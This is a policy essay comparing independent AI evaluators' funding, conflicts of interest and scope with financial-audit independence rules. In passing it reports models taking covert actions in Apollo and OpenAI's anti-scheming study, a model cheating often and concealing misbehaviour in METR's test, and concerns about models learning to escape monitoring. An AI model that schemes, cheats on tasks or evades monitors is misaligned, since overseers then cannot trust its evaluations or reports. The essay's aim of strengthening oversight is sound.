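AVERI also refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts donations from other employees. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that several non-executive employees and former employees had donated and that no single donor had provided a majority of the money. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which was to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage told Kahn that the employees who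 gave were "people who know where the bodies are buried" and wanted more accountability. That is plausible, and critics inside a company may be the least likely to want a lenient audit. But METR's rule avoids relying on donors' motives, which outsiders can't check.

AVERI accepts free credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest from the research lab MINT. In August 2026 AVERI published a pilot evaluation of one of Google's models, in which encryption kept the test questions secret from Google and the model secret from AVERI. When someone on X asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for it, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work" and pointed to its policy. His answer was clear, but evaluation reports should disclose this themselves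 so that readers don't have to ask on social media.

### The case for charging

Companies have paid their own auditors for more than a century. The IESBA acknowledges in IFAC's *Final Pronouncement Fees* that fees negotiated with and paid by the client might threaten independence, but says that users of accounts generally accept the practice. Evaluators that charge can also point out that their clients are among the richest companies in the world. FAR.AI and Epoch both give as a reason to charge that when a non-profit tests a company's model for free, its donors pay for part of that company's product development.

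Income from fees also grows with the number of evaluations, because each developer can pay for the ones it wants. Donations may not keep up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which proposes a pooled fund, calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". METR said that it competes directly with AI companies for researchers, and that the salaries those companies offer made fundraising a limit on its hiring. An evaluator that can't match those salaries may lose researchers who could have caught a developer's mistake.

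The audit precedent is weaker than it looks, though. People accept that companies pay their auditors partly because independent directors choose the auditor, regulators inspect its work and investors can see the fee. Apollo can copy the price but can't supply these safeguards by itself. Even with the safeguards in place, South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, told the international ethics board for accountants (IESBA) during its consultation on fees that people in many discussions still objected to companies paying their auditors. IRBA doubted that the new wording would change how auditors and clients behave.

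The small number of possible clients is an even bigger problem. An evaluator funded entirely by fees, with its work split evenly among clients, would need at least seven developers to keep each below 15 per cent of its income. There are hardly that many frontier developers, and not all of them buy evaluations. So a specialist in frontier models that charges a fair price will normally fail the test that auditors must pass, unless most of its income comes from elsewhere. FAR.AI's 10 per cent cap guarantees that it does, but leaves the organisation relying on donors for nearly all its income, which weakens the argument that fees let the work grow.

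### The case for refusing

If an evaluator takes no cash from a developer, the developer can't put pressure on it by withholding a fee. Readers can understand this rule without seeing any accounts, and a single payment would show that the evaluator had broken it. METR also argues that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research, rather than the research a client would buy. That matters for work that developers are unlikely to commission, such as a report showing that the public has an incomplete picture of how fast a company is progressing.

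Donors have influence too, however. The gifts with stated amounts on Epoch's list add up to about $50 million since 2022, of which about $47.8 million, or 96 per cent, came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. The total leaves out smaller gifts, one gift listed without an amount, and all paid contracts. An auditor that got that share of its fees from one client could not keep the client for long. The comparison isn't exact, because Coefficient Giving is not a developer whose models Epoch tests, but Epoch would struggle to survive a quarrel with it. Epoch deserves credit for disclosing enough for readers to calculate this. Other evaluators may depend just as much on one donor without anyone outside knowing.

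Donors to this field may also want particular answers. Many give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger might worry about its next grant. Audit rules deal mainly with pressure from the client, which usually wants good news, but a donor-funded evaluator can face pressure to report bad news. METR's agreement that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low is some evidence against such a bias, though it is only one case. One of AVERI's donors also has a commercial interest. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI and writes its own standards, and Brundage told Kahn that it gave money because it values auditing as a way to check compliance with those standards.

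A donor to an evaluator may also own part of a developer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR thanks both organisations for support, and Epoch AI lists gifts from both and from Tallinn. There is no public sign that either man has tried to influence an evaluation, and METR breaks no rule of its own, since its ban covers employees and not investors. But the SEC doesn't let an auditor borrow money from a shareholder with significant influence over the client. An evaluator that reports on Anthropic should at least disclose which of its large donors have a stake in the company.

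For now, refusing developers' cash seems the safer policy for an evaluator that reviews confidential evidence and tells the public whether to believe it. There are too few clients to spread the risk of depending on one, and no audit committee separates the evaluator from the managers who pay. Charging is easier to defend for measurements that others can repeat, provided the evaluator publishes the fee. Either policy loses most of its benefit if the evaluator still needs something else from the developer.

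### Free tokens and credits

Evaluators that refuse cash still accept in-kind support. Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Large experiments with AI agents can use billions of tokens, so free access or credits can save an evaluator a lot of money. METR uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering.

Those uses should be treated differently. When a developer lets METR run an unreleased model to evaluate it, the free tokens resemble the records that a company opens to its auditor, who isn't expected to pay to see them. The EU's Code of Practice commits developers to giving outside evaluators computing budgets and engineering support as well as access to the model. Charging evaluators for these resources would only make evaluations smaller.

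Free tokens for the evaluator's own research and engineering are closer to a gift. In its earlier appeal, METR said that several developers gave it ongoing free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them, and it listed this access as another conflicting incentive. The IESBA's code forbids auditors to accept more than trivial gifts from a client. The SEC's rule allows an auditor of a software company to use the company's software, but only as an ordinary customer.

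Nicolaisen's warning about voluntary bonuses applies well to this kind of support. Even if a developer never threatens to end the free access, the evaluator's staff know that next year's research depends on it. METR has published enough unwelcome findings about Anthropic to suggest that it can resist this pressure, but safeguards for evaluators shouldn't depend on the evaluators' character.

An evaluator can solve part of the problem fairly cheaply by paying the normal price for publicly sold models and accepting free access only for evaluations and for models that nobody can buy. Epoch's donor list includes $600,000 from Coefficient Giving for a computing budget, so donors will sometimes pay for this. It would cost METR more, though possibly not an unreasonable amount for an organisation that has just raised $71 million in commitments. The developer would still control access to its unreleased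 models, however much the evaluator paid.

### Working out fee dependence

A hypothetical evaluator has $12 million in cash income this year, including $3 million in fees from one developer. That developer also gives it credits with a list price of $1 million, which the evaluator doesn't count as income.

If only cash counts, the evaluator's fee dependence is 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. Adding the credits to both the developer's contribution and the total raises it to (3 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1), or about 31 per cent. A dollar of credits may cost the developer much less than a dollar, however. If the credits count at half their list price, fee dependence is 3.5 ÷ 12.5, or 28 per cent.

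All three figures are far above 15 per cent. If the evaluator were an audit firm under the IESBA's code and the figures stayed the same, it would have to consider an outside review in the second year and resign after the fifth. To bring the cash figure down to 15 per cent and keep the client, it would have to raise its total income to $20 million by finding another $8 million from other sources, or cut the developer's fees to about $1.6 million.

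If the evaluator refuses the fees and raises the whole $12 million from donors, but keeps the credits, its cash dependence falls to zero. Counting the credits, its dependence is 1 ÷ 13, or about 8 per cent. The credits alone would pass 15 per cent only if they were worth more than about $2.1 million. Refusing cash therefore makes a real difference, but the size of the remaining support depends on the value of the credits, which evaluators seldom publish.

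The calculation requires four figures: total income, the cash from each developer, the credits from each developer, and the value of those credits. The table shows what the evaluators disclose in their published policies and funding lists.

| Evaluator | Cash from developers | Free tokens or credits | Figures still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Accepted, and called "significant" | Value of the tokens from each developer; amount from each donor |
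| AVERI | None from companies or their executives | Accepted from six companies | Value of the credits; amount from each donor |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | Not addressed by name | Fees from each client; total income |
| FAR.AI | Market-rate fees, at most 10% of revenue in all | Not addressed | Share from each developer |
| SecureBio | Costs, on some engagements | Not addressed | Share of income from each developer |
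| Epoch AI | Fees at least on a par with consultants' | Not addressed | Amount of each developer contract |

Tax filings fill only some of the gaps. American charities publish a yearly return, Form 990, which gives their total revenue. It often appears many months after the year ends, and the public version usually omits donors' names. The instructions also tell charities to leave donated services out of revenue, so free use of a model may never appear. Developers could supply the missing numbers, but Item 14 of Form 10-K covers only payments to a company's financial auditor, and a developer whose shares don't trade publicly doesn't file the form. METR's confidentiality policy also covers its funding, so the absence of a disclosure doesn't show that there was nothing to disclose.

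One sentence in the evaluator's report would be enough. A hypothetical evaluator could write: "The developer paid us $3 million this year, 25 per cent of our income, and gave us credits with a list price of $1 million, of which we used $400,000 for this evaluation; no payment or credit depends on our findings." The developer could publish the same information in its system card, following the audit model, so that readers could compare the two accounts. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check whether evaluators follow their published policies on fees.

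### Whether higher fees lead to worse audits

Who pays an evaluator, and whether the payment is disclosed, matters partly because fees may affect the evaluator's conclusions. Researchers could test this for financial auditors after the SEC began requiring companies to publish what they paid their auditors in 2001.

Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson published the best-known early result in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002). They collected fee data from the statements that about 3,000 companies sent to shareholders in the first half of 2001. They then looked for two signs that managers had adjusted profits, which a strict auditor should limit. One was profit that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. The other was the size of "discretionary accruals". Accruals are the part of reported profit that hasn't arrived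 as cash, such as sales on credit. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate each company's normal accruals from its sales and equipment, and treated the rest as the managers' choice.

Companies that bought relatively more consulting and other non-audit work from their auditor showed more of both signs. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer, perhaps because a larger fee buys more checking. Share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, so some investors seem to have seen the fees as bad news.

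Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew challenged this in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), using a similar sample from the same year. They pointed out that unusually good or bad results also produce unusual accruals, without any manipulation. Once they adjusted for performance, the link remained only for accruals that lowered profit, which a manager pressuring an auditor would not normally want. They found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

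In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied 1,158 companies in financial distress to see whether auditors who earned higher fees were less likely to warn that a company might not survive the next year. Managers dislike this "going concern" warning because it can scare off lenders. The researchers found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed their wish to keep the client happy.

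The three studies provide little evidence that high fees routinely corrupt audits, but they don't show that fees are harmless. Each estimates an average effect across many companies, and a few disasters like Enron may not show up in an average. Companies also choose how much to buy from their auditors, so those with high fees may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The going-concern study is the most relevant to evaluators, because it tests whether an examiner will give the public bad news about a paying client. Its reassuring result depends on conditions that evaluators only partly share. Like an audit firm, METR or Apollo would suffer badly if it were found to have gone easy on a client. But investors regularly sue auditors over failed audits, and it is much less clear who could sue an evaluator over a careless report, or for what.

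Nobody can run the same tests on evaluators, because frontier evaluations number in the dozens and almost none come with a published fee. Auditing researchers had thousands of companies and a fee for each one, and the record has grown since. *Audit Fees Dataset (2001-Present)*, a commercial collection, holds more than 139,000 yearly entries for over 10,000 companies. There may never be enough frontier evaluations for a statistical study, but if the fees were published, readers could at least compare an evaluator's reports on developers that pay it with its reports on those that don't.

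## Other work, shareholdings and job moves

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still have reasons to go easy on it. Its staff may have helped build what they are now judging, own shares in the company, or hope to work there. Accountants call the first problem self-review, because people rarely search hard for mistakes in their own work and are embarrassed to find one. Shareholdings create self-interest, because an unfavourable report could cost its writer money. Job moves can create self-interest too. They also create familiarity, because people tend to accept explanations too easily from staff they worked with for years.

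### Work an auditor may not do for a client

Section 201 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars an audit firm from doing eight kinds of work for a listed company while auditing it: bookkeeping; designing or installing financial information systems; appraisals and valuations; actuarial work; internal audit; management and human resources functions; broking, investment advice and investment banking; and legal work or expert services unrelated to the audit. The PCAOB can add others. The firm may sell most other services, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

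The SEC imposes these bans because an auditor shouldn't audit its own work, act as the client's management or argue the client's case. It allows the first five kinds of work when it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor won't have to check the results during the audit. Auditors may also tell a client that its controls over payments are weak and suggest a repair, as long as the client designs and makes it.

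Most of the list has a rough equivalent in AI evaluation.

| Banned for auditors | Nearest equivalent for an evaluator | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Drafting part of the developer's risk report | The evaluator would check its own argument |
| Designing financial systems | Building safeguards that the developer later cites as evidence of safety | The evaluator would have to report its own failure |
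| Internal audit | Running the developer's routine safety tests, then confirming the results | No outsider would have checked them |
| Management functions | Helping to decide whether to release a model | The evaluator would share the blame for a bad decision |
| Legal and expert services | Arguing the developer's case to a regulator | The evaluator would have taken a side |

Evaluators have published much less about their other work, shareholdings and job moves than about fees. Apollo Research refuses work that would misrepresent its research, but its published rules don't list services it won't provide to a developer it evaluates. METR's published summary of its conflict-of-interest policy doesn't list prohibited services either, but it links to a longer version. Anyone assessing a METR report should check the longer version for a list of prohibited work, a rule on shareholdings and a rule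 on former employers.

### Joint research between an evaluator and a developer

Apollo and OpenAI have worked together on the danger that Apollo tests for, which is scheming, or pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In September 2025 they published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training can stop models from doing this. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

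Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming before its release in December 2024, and did the same for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, a month before the joint study. If OpenAI uses the new training method in later models and Apollo tests them, Apollo will be judging a method it helped to develop. It would have some professional reason to hope that the method works, even without any payment.

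Even so, there is a good case for the collaboration. Apollo could study models during training, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't allow. The paper also reported limits that a partner wanting only to flatter OpenAI would have played down. The trained models still failed seriously on rare occasions, and they more often recognised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

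The paper lists authors from both organisations, but someone who reads only a later system card may not know about the relationship. Apollo's policy rules out grants and investments from developers outside its evaluation contracts but doesn't limit joint research, so it wouldn't necessarily prevent the overlap. The simplest fix is for Apollo to disclose any joint work on the same danger in each evaluation report. Disclosure wouldn't be enough to support a claim that the joint method had made a new model safe, and OpenAI should ask another evaluator to check such a claim.

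### Testing a safeguard, then reviewing claims about it

METR's overlapping roles are harder to classify. METR reported weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, then reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. If Anthropic fixed the weaknesses and cited the monitoring as a reason to consider the risk low, METR would be judging a safeguard it had helped improve.

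Auditors do something similar every year when they report weak controls and later check whether the client has fixed them. METR would go beyond what auditors are allowed to do if it designed the new monitoring system or chose which weaknesses to leave unfixed. Attacking the system also makes METR better qualified to judge the repair, so a ban on doing both would remove a good check to prevent a fairly small conflict of interest.

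Advising a developer on its methods comes closer to the work that independence rules bar auditors from doing. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download, along with what OpenAI did in response. An evaluator that shapes an experiment can't give a fully independent opinion on whether it was sound. But METR called the work a methodology review and published its advice, so readers can see which parts of the design METR influenced.

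METR also helped invent the kind of policy under which developers now write risk reports. In 2023 it described and promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. METR says most major developers have since adopted this approach, so it might be slow to conclude that the approach doesn't work. This conflict of interest is mild, since METR proposed the idea publicly and for the whole industry. Similarly, accountants who help write accounting standards are still allowed to audit companies that follow them.

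### Firms that build the test and report the score

Some commercial firms sell developers simulated tasks for training models, and the same kind of firm may evaluate models for a system card. A good score could then mean that the model has become more capable in general, or that it was trained on tasks very similar to those in the test. Only someone who knows what the developer bought can tell which is more likely.

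This question came up publicly with FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI funded and Epoch AI built. Epoch also reported how well OpenAI's models did on it. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material it had. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot check an unwritten promise. The held-back problems are the better safeguard, because a model that had only memorised the others would do noticeably worse on them.

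An evaluator that sells both services should say so in its report and should test with material that the developer has never seen. It should also use separate staff for each service, though in a firm of 30 people the two groups will probably still talk to each other.

### Shares in the company under examination

Under SEC rules, an audit firm loses its independence if the firm, anyone on the audit team or anyone who supervises them directly owns even one share in the client. The rule also covers the other partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependants of all these people. Indirect holdings are allowed if they aren't material, so an auditor can usually keep a broad index fund that contains the client's shares.

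Rules like this have to be enforced. In January 2000, the SEC published the results of an inquiry at PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest audit firms. Nearly half of its American partners had admitted at least one breach of the independence rules, and the firm's staff had reported about 8,000 breaches in total. Spot checks then found that more than three-quarters of the partners checked had left something out of their reports. Many of the breaches were probably careless, but these partners failed to list their own investments correctly even though they were trained in the rules and knew that someone was checking.

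Apollo removes anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in a developer from the evaluation of that developer. This is a clear rule, and stronger than disclosure alone, but the published version leaves several questions open:

- Who decides that someone has a financial interest, and does anyone check?
- Does a husband's or wife's holding count?
- Does the rule reach a manager who isn't on the evaluation but sets the pay of those who are?
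- Will the report say that someone stepped aside?

Brundage and colleagues call for auditors of AI companies to be required to disclose their financial relationships. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but they can't know by how much. Suppose an auditor who used to work for a developer still has $3 million of its shares. If the auditor's critical report lowered the share price by 5%, the auditor would lose $150,000. Few people would trust that auditor, even if the shareholding were disclosed.

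A sensible rule would bar the lead evaluator, and anyone else who can change or approve the conclusions, from holding a direct stake in the developer. Other team members could hold stakes if they disclosed them and took no part in the final judgement. A small organisation could follow this rule without dismissing anyone.

Until recently, it was difficult to require evaluators to sell their shares in AI developers, because shares in private companies are hard to sell and former employees often had to wait for the developer to arrange a buyer. A public listing such as Anthropic's removes most of this difficulty once any initial ban on sales by insiders has expired. Promising to give shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the owner can still change their mind until the gift is made.

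Audit rules also do not address holdings in a client's competitors, and Apollo's rule likewise covers only holdings in the organisation it is evaluating. This gap matters for frontier AI because there are so few developers that bad news for one may be good news for another. Someone who owns OpenAI shares could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. Evaluators should therefore ask their staff about shares in every frontier developer, and treat a large holding in a direct rival as a reason to step aside.

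The owners of an evaluator can have such ties too. The venture capital firm Sequoia has invested in both OpenAI and Irregular, the security testing firm. That doesn't show that anyone has influenced a test, but Irregular should mention it in its reports on OpenAI because few readers will know.

### When an auditor joins the client

Under section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for the firm during the year before the current audit began. The SEC extends this ban to other jobs with influence over the accounts. A company that hires such a person too soon must find a new auditor, though the person may still take the job. Both the company and the audit firm therefore have a reason to delay the move.

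The one-year wait covers only recent job moves. It would have made no difference to Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had left Andersen about a decade before the collapse. The EU requires the main partners on a listed company's audit to wait two years, which wouldn't have helped either.

A different rule covers moves from the client to the auditor. Someone who leaves a company can join its audit firm the next day and work for other clients. That person can't take part in, or influence, the audit of any period in which they worked for the company.

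Studies disagree about how much these moves matter. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found more signs of adjusted profits at companies that had a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. In *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (2005), Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell found no such pattern among companies that hired finance executives straight from their auditor. Neither study could observe the judgements auditors made while hoping for a job with the client.

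### People who move between developers and evaluators

Many of the leading people in AI evaluation used to work for a developer. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started METR. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, about 15 months before AVERI's public launch. Tom Cunningham, an economist on METR's technical staff, left OpenAI in 2025. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's testing institute.

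Former employees of AI developers are valuable to evaluators because they know which internal records exist, which tests staff consider weak, and when an answer sounds rehearsed. They may also still have obligations to their former employer. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released most former staff from these agreements. Evaluators should still ask every new recruit about such agreements, because someone who has promised not to criticise a developer can't honestly sign a report on it.

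Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves in either direction between the industry and audit roles. However, a strict wait could leave a small field short of staff. METR names 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and its careers page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies. If everyone who left a developer had to spend a year away from evaluation, many would join another developer instead.

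The objection is strong against a rule that covers everyone and every company, but much weaker against the rule for auditors who come from a client, which bars them only from certain work for their old employer. Under a similar rule, someone who left OpenAI last month could evaluate Anthropic's models, provided they had no large stake in OpenAI. They could also answer factual questions for a team evaluating OpenAI, under a lead with no ties to the company. They should not help judge any model or policy they worked on, even after a year, because developers work on a model for many months.

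This arrangement needs a team, but some evaluations involve only one or a few people. A single METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and three people worked on the Hugging Face investigation. When one person does the whole job, there is no separate lead to balance that person's loyalties. For evaluations this small, the evaluator should assign someone without ties, or ask a second organisation to review the conclusions before publication.

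Moves from evaluator to developer call for more caution, because an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of a job. A waiting period would do the field little harm, since it keeps people in evaluation for longer, although some recruits may dislike giving up the option to move. The contract could forbid the developer to hire the lead evaluator for a year. But California, where METR and several developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from changing jobs, and its courts have struck down some no-hire clauses between companies. An evaluation organization could instead copy section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and promise not to evaluate a developer for a year after the developer hires the person who led the last engagement. That would leave the individual free to change jobs, but the public would lose a competent evaluator of that developer's models for the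 year.

A less demanding rule from the accountants' ethics code would help in the meantime. Members of an audit team must tell their firm when they start talking to a client about working there. The firm can then take them off the audit and have a colleague review the important judgements they made. Evaluators could adopt this rule without a developer's consent.

Familiarity with a company doesn't always make an evaluator lenient. METR disclosed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it had used some non-public information from an earlier review, as well as new material from Anthropic, and it still rejected the company's supporting evidence. To judge the reviewers as well as the evidence, readers would also need to know whether anyone who worked on the review had been employed by Anthropic or owned shares in it.

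## Who decides what is examined

A developer can mislead an evaluator by choosing what the evaluator sees, even if the evaluator has no fees, shares or former colleagues at stake. Company managers may likewise want to steer an auditor away from a warehouse they know is half empty. Audit rules therefore give the client little say over the examination and require the auditor to tell readers when missing evidence has weakened it.

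### How auditors keep control of the work

US securities law requires a listed company to provide a full set of accounts each year with an auditor's opinion on them. The company therefore can't choose what the audit covers, for example by asking for an opinion on its sales and leaving out its debts.

The PCAOB then sets the minimum work an auditor must do. Its *Auditing Standards* include separate standards on written statements from management, on events after the year-end, and on what to do if an auditor discovers after signing that it left out a procedure. An auditor can do more than the standards require but can't agree with the client to do less. Under *AS 3101*, an auditor may give a clean opinion only if it followed the standards and concluded that the accounts are fair.

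Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's 2003 rule under that section also covers pressure to skip a procedure that auditing standards require. The SEC's examples of improper influence include threatening to cancel a contract, or trying to have a partner removed from the audit, because the auditor objects to the company's accounting. Enron's complaint about Carl Bass looks a lot like the second example, but it came before the law. Only the SEC can enforce section 303 in civil cases, so investors can't sue under it.

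Section 303 protects only auditors of financial accounts. A manager who lied to an AI evaluator about how the company had trained a model would not violate it, though the lie might breach a contract or break another law.

### When the auditor can't get the evidence

Suppose that a company has $200 million of assets, including $30 million of stock in a warehouse that the auditor hasn't been able to visit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which covers opinions that are not clean, the auditor's decision runs roughly like this:

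1. **Is a necessary procedure missing?** The auditor needed to see the stock and didn't, so there is a possible scope limitation. The cause could be the client, bad timing or poor records.
2. **Can other evidence fill the gap?** The auditor might count the stock a month later and work backwards through the delivery records. If that satisfies it, there is no significant limitation and the opinion need not mention the problem, according to a note quoted in the PCAOB's *AI 23*, a set of official interpretations.
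3. **How much could the gap matter?** The auditor considers the size and nature of the possible error and how many parts of the accounts it would affect. An error in this warehouse could be large, but it would mostly affect stock and profit.
4. **Who caused it?** If a flood closed the warehouse, a qualified opinion may be enough. If managers refused entry and the restriction is significant, the auditor should ordinarily give a disclaimer, meaning that it declines to give any opinion.

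An auditor cannot give an adverse opinion here, because that would mean stating that the accounts are wrong without knowing whether they are. Nor may an auditor who has found serious errors use a disclaimer to avoid reporting them. The international standard, *ISA 705 (Revised)*, uses the same three forms. Under international standards, auditors must also turn down an audit if its proposed terms contain a limit that would lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires them to accept.

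The PCAOB is strict about wording too. A qualified opinion must use a phrase like "except for", because "subject to" isn't forceful enough, and the exception must refer to possible errors in the accounts, not just the gap in the audit. The auditor must explain the limitation in its own report and can't leave that to the client. An auditor giving a disclaimer must state all its substantive reasons but must not list the procedures it carried out, since a long list could make the disclaimer look less serious. For the same reason, it can't give "piecemeal" opinions on the parts of the accounts it did check.

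A narrow question is not a scope limitation, however. A client may ask for an opinion on its balance sheet alone, and the auditor can give a clean opinion if it has all the evidence behind the balance sheet and performs every procedure it considers necessary. The lack of evidence that nobody could have yet is not a scope limitation either. An auditor can't know how a lawsuit will end, but it can object if managers won't show it the lawyers' letters. Similarly, an AI evaluator shouldn't be faulted for lacking proof of how a model will behave next year, but it has a scope limitation if it needs existing records of how the developer trained the model and can't see them.

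### What developers decide

No law or regulator sets the minimum work for an AI evaluation, and AEF-1 leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. The developer usually decides which version of the model the evaluator gets, when, and with how much access, and often helps choose the question to be studied. An evaluator can therefore be completely independent in its method and still study a question that suits the developer.

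Evaluators still benefit from controlling the method. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version to test. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. METR chose the tasks and decided how to score them. This control mattered a great deal because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

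METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. If OpenAI had controlled the method, it could have chosen whichever figure it preferred.

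METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An auditor would recognise this use of other evidence to fill a gap, but would want to check the scores supplied by the client.

The access also limited which questions METR could answer. METR had noticed bad habits in the model, such as concealing misbehaviour, and thought it was a good sign that these could be detected. But it worried that future models might show fewer of them only because they had learned to escape detection. METR wrote that pre-release testing could not settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer can therefore prevent a question from being answered by limiting access, even if it never refuses the question.

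METR lists its September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 as a "partnership", as it does the GPT-5.6 Sol test. The label shows that the developer took part, but not who chose the version, the dates or the question. Readers need a list of what the evaluator received and, ideally, what it asked for but didn't get. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it runs such tests partly to pilot arrangements for outside evaluators, so the terms may well change from one test to the next.

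A developer has less influence over the scope of an evaluation that also covers its competitors. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company could still refuse to take part, but none could easily have chosen a convenient month or a subject on which it alone looked good.

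### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When an evaluator reviews a developer's risk report, the developer has already chosen the subject and written the argument. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report considered nine ways in which sabotage by its models might lead to a catastrophe. It didn't cover other dangers, such as a model helping a novice make biological weapons. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the substance of the argument and on the planned redactions, and METR could criticise any step and suggest missing ones.

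METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that Anthropic wasn't withholding anything essential. Auditors get similar confirmations from management in a signed letter, and they can't give a clean opinion if management refuses to sign. METR had no such rule to rely on, but Anthropic completed the checklist anyway, although METR could not publish the answers.

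METR then asked for more detail in five areas:

| What METR asked about | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|
| How Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors | Evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model | Evidence |
| How much more computing went into each new model | A little information at first and more later, but METR couldn't directly verify the estimates |
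| Whether training had made the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour | An initial answer that the pressure was negligible, then evidence that it might not have been |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle | A statement that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage |

The fourth request justified the exercise. Anthropic looked into its first answer only because METR asked for details, and it then revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests the first answer was dishonest, but an evaluator allowed only to collect written answers would have relied on it.

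METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one employee, who didn't substantially contradict the checklist. METR reports no outright refusal, but one interview is a weak check on a company's answers.

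Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR needed to say which version it had judged. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also specified that it had reviewed drafts from 11 February and 3 March, and it promised an updated review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a developer could obtain a favourable review and then alter the text. In its full review, METR (2026) also used evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own measurement of the model and early results from unreleased tests.

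Later reviews covered less of each report. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered one section of the February report. That autumn, METR reviewed two sections of the August report, on misalignment and automated research.

METR's two reviews did not cover biological and chemical weapons, another main subject of the August report. That is reasonable because METR specialises in autonomous AI, but it means the reviews are not a verdict on the whole report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz also found it odd that Anthropic left cyber risks out of its core threats. He noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't. The trust is probably Anthropic's closest equivalent to an audit committee, since it could ask for a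 review of a section that managers would rather not have examined.

### The Hugging Face investigation

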